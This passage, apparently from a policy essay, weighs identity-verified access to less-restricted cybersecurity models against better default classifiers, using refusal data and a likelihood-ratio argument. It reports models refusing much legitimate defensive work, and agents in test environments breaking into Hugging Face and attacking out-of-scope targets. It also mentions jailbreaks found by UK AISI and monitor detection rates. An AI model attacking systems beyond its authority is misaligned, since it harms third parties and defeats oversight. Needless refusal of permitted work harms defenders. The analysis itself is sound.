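| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the cybersecurity filter around GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On this test, removing the filter allowed only one more request in 200, because the model refused nearly all the rest. A looser filter is therefore almost useless to a penetration tester unless the developer also provides a model that will do the work. In biology, however, Wintermute and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter did most of the blocking.

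OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for code review, malware analysis and incident response, which this test doesn't cover, so the 2.0% doesn't show that the tier is useless. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access could handle "the vast majority of legitimate defensive workflows", but it gives no completion rate for them. Most defenders would find that rate more useful than the one in the table.

The 95% figure also calls for some caution because OpenAI wrote the test and doesn't report the number of requests, and a model can complete a request by producing an exploit that doesn't work. Until November, some Daybreak Red customers had no access to the model that achieved the 95%.

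### Blocks that remain after approval

OpenAI warned on its June help page for the programme that approval does not "remove all safeguards or all refusals" for verified users. It told approved users who still saw a safety message to check that they were using the approved workspace and model, and to contact support if a clearly defensive request remained blocked.

Many of these blocks are intentional. OpenAI still blocks requests for help with stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems, even when they come from verified defenders. But the August test suggests that GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused a lot of work it was meant to do. It declined about 43% of the advanced requests, and OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had complained of "persistent refusals".

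The claim that OpenAI's safeguards mistakenly stopped people from verifying themselves has less support. OpenAI's public records don't appear to confirm it. The help page says approval isn't automatic, so some applicants presumably fail, but that doesn't show that any were wrongly rejected.

A credential may also do nothing to prevent one of the newer kinds of interruption, because showing that a user is honest doesn't show whether the agent is acting within its authority. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is doing something unauthorised, and pauses or stops the task if it finds any. Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work with no obvious link to security, including long tasks by agents.

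### What a credential says about the odds

When an expert and an attacker send the same words, evidence about the sender can still tell them apart. The strength of a credential as evidence depends on how much more often legitimate users have it than malicious users do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of every million security requests are malicious. Verified people send 40% of the legitimate requests but only one of the 1,000 malicious ones. The likelihood ratio for a credential is then:

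0.001 / 0.4 = 1/400

A credential divides the odds that a request is malicious by 400, lowering the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 400,000. The lack of a credential is much weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.999 / 0.6, or about 1.7. It raises the chance of malice only to about 1 in 600, so nearly everyone outside the programme is still innocent.

The next table shows what happens if the programme grows to cover 95% of legitimate requests without admitting any more attackers.

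| Legitimate requests from verified users | Chance of malice with a credential | Chance of malice without one |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 1 in 400,000 | About 1 in 600 |
| 95% | About 1 in 950,000 | About 1 in 51 |

As more honest people get verified, those who remain unverified look more suspicious. A developer would then have a stronger reason to use a strict default filter, although 50 of every 51 people the filter blocked would still be innocent.

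Under the safety-margin rule, the credential can change whether the developer should answer a request. Suppose a wrong block costs a security firm $2,000 and answering a malicious request does $100 million of expected harm. The developer should answer when the chance of malice is below about 1 in 50,000. With 40% coverage, the developer should answer verified users and block everyone else, even though their requests are identical.

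A credential is evidence that a user is legitimate because it is harder for attackers to get, whereas they can type "I'm authorised" as easily as anyone else.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and qualified attackers

The invented example assumes that only one malicious request in 1,000 comes from a verified account. If eight in 1,000 did, 1 in 50,000 verified requests would be malicious, and the developer would have no reason to favour verified accounts. An agent running on a single stolen account could send eight requests in minutes. Attackers also have more reason to steal a valuable credential, so it may become less reliable once they know what it gives access to.

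OpenAI has responded mainly with stronger account security. From 1 June, individuals who used its most permissive models needed phishing-resistant logins, and from 1 September, all individual Daybreak accounts needed hardware security keys. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved networks. These measures make accounts harder for outsiders to take over, but they don't stop an employee from misusing their own account.

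Malicious experts are even harder to exclude, because they can pass an identity check using their real identities. Verification can discourage them, since they would be committing a crime under their own name, but it only weakly deters a state that can give its hackers genuine passports and jobs at real security companies.

Adding more checks helps less if the same attackers can pass all of them. Suppose one check admits 20% of malicious applicants and another admits 10%. If the checks are independent, 2% pass both. But if everyone who passes the second check has taken over the identity of a real security employee, they may all pass the first too, in which case the two checks together still admit 10%. Treating repeated flags on one account as independent is the same kind of mistake.

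Monitoring can catch some of the people who get through. Unusual patterns on an account can lead to automated or human review, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Possible responses include restricting the account, banning it or asking the user to apply for trusted access. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company considers high-risk, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Specialists whose ordinary work is flagged may face these measures too.

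Even an honest and competent user may have an agent that attacks the wrong target. In July, agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a task. OpenAI later built a test that gives a model a difficult assignment surrounded by easy targets it has no permission to attack. According to Riley, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those targets in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. The improvement came from training the model, and an identity check could not have produced it.

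### Broad access or a small circle

OpenAI argues for admitting as many legitimate defenders as possible. It wrote in April that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria that software could check, so that small organisations would have the same chance of approval as large ones and a programme could grow without a reviewer reading every application.

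The easiest facts to check aren't the most relevant. Software can compare a face with a passport, but it can't easily tell whether someone is a good penetration tester or has a client's permission. More attackers will pass if OpenAI relies on easily checked facts, but asking for stronger evidence, such as published research, will exclude capable people who haven't published.

The case for limiting access to a small group is strongest for the most dangerous models. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers because of fears that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands. *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to a small vetted group in June at the US government's request.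 With so few customers, people can review each one carefully and watch how they use the model.

A small group with access can also help people who never get it. During early research on Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of them, which protects everyone who installs the updates. This works well for widely used software, but it doesn't help a hospital clean up after a break-in, because that work depends on the hospital's own logs and machines.

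Restricting GPT-6 Cyber to a small group adds less protection if outsiders can already use a similar model. The security laboratory Irregular found it broadly comparable to Astra, which is available to the public with safeguards, though GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. An attacker who got past Astra's safeguards would therefore have most of the same ability without passing an identity check.

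Other companies have made similar choices. In September, Google gave vetted cybersecurity defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic introduced its three tiers a week later. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals could join Daybreak Red, whereas Anthropic's Red Team Access accepts only organisations.

### Better classifiers instead of gates

Improving the safeguards that apply to everyone would help people who can't or don't want to verify their identity. Some evidence suggests that a model can become safer and less obstructive at the same time. In OpenAI's tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones. These tests measured the model without its external filters, and they covered sensitive subjects in general rather than penetration testing.

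The results for biology are mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests about advanced biology, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5. The share of unsafe answers rose from 4.2% to 5.7% on the most severe requests and from 7.4% to 8.9% on dual-use ones, which OpenAI calls a slight safety regression. Some of the drop in refusals may therefore have come from the model being more lenient, although the drop was much larger than the rise in unsafe answers.

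The default filters have often become stricter. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and the company acknowledged that this could hinder harmless users. It also called account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and presented trusted access as a better route for defenders whom its systems wrongly flag. The programme is thus partly a remedy for the default safeguards' errors, but it could also reduce the pressure to fix them, because the professionals most likely to complain have another option.

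Better classifiers can't entirely replace identity checks, because a legitimate user and an attacker can send identical requests. Classifiers also miss some attacks. OpenAI's monitoring caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases in a set of difficult examples. The UK AISI found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, often within hours, that worked across many forbidden requests. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which ordinary attackers can't, so attackers might take longer.

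A developer can therefore improve the default filter for tasks that visibly differ from attacks, and reserve identity checks for tasks that don't. Requiring people to verify their identity before asking for secure code would give them extra work only because the classifier misclassifies their requests.

### Privacy and unequal access

Applicants give up some privacy to be trusted. Individuals have to prove who they are, and OpenAI monitors how they use their access. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't store a customer's requests and answers. In April, the company warned that it might limit its more permissive models for customers with zero data retention because it couldn't see what they were doing. A security firm may therefore fail to qualify if its contracts forbid outside storage of client data.

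O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricting the model to vetted companies gives large firms a head start, while independent open-source maintainers have to deal with the flaws that automated tools find. This criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber's first release but applies less to Daybreak Blue, which accepts individuals. OpenAI had also provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects by April.

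Money can reduce part of the inequality. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. Subsidies help a poor hospital that qualifies for access, but not someone who can't pass the checks.

OpenAI also restricts trusted access for what it calls high-risk entities and jurisdictions. This is understandable, since some governments can force local companies to cooperate with their hackers. But a person's country is weak evidence of their intent. If one in 100 security requests from a country were malicious, ten times the share in the earlier example, 99 in 100 would still be legitimate. Defenders there may use the same software and face the same attacks as defenders elsewhere.

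Some organisations may be able to use the models indirectly. The June rules prohibited approved customers from passing on their access or building it into products for others. But that month OpenAI also launched a separate programme to bring its security tools into other vendors' products, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme*. A small business could use such a product without applying for access itself, although it would be limited to what the vendor had built.

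### Comparable access for biologists

OpenAI has a separate programme called Trusted Access for Biology Research, which grew out of its earlier Life Science Special Access. It lets vetted organisations use the company's main models for some dual-use work that the default safeguards restrict, such as troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment or improving a method for growing a toxin. OpenAI still monitors this use and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Its description of the programme includes no completion rate like the one for security work, so the programme's effect on refusals is unknown.

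The scheme is for organisations, so a biologist without a suitable institution is in a worse position than an independent security researcher. A practical reason for the difference is that dangerous biological work usually needs a laboratory, and an institution can confirm that a scientist has one, along with safety rules and colleagues who would notice something strange.

But a laboratory also makes a malicious scientist more dangerous. In the invented example, a credential reduced the chance of malice by a factor of 400. If a trained scientist with a laboratory could do ten times as much harm with the same answer, the credential would reduce the expected harm by only a factor of 40. The credential would still be valuable evidence, but a developer who considered only the chance of malice would overestimate the protection tenfold.
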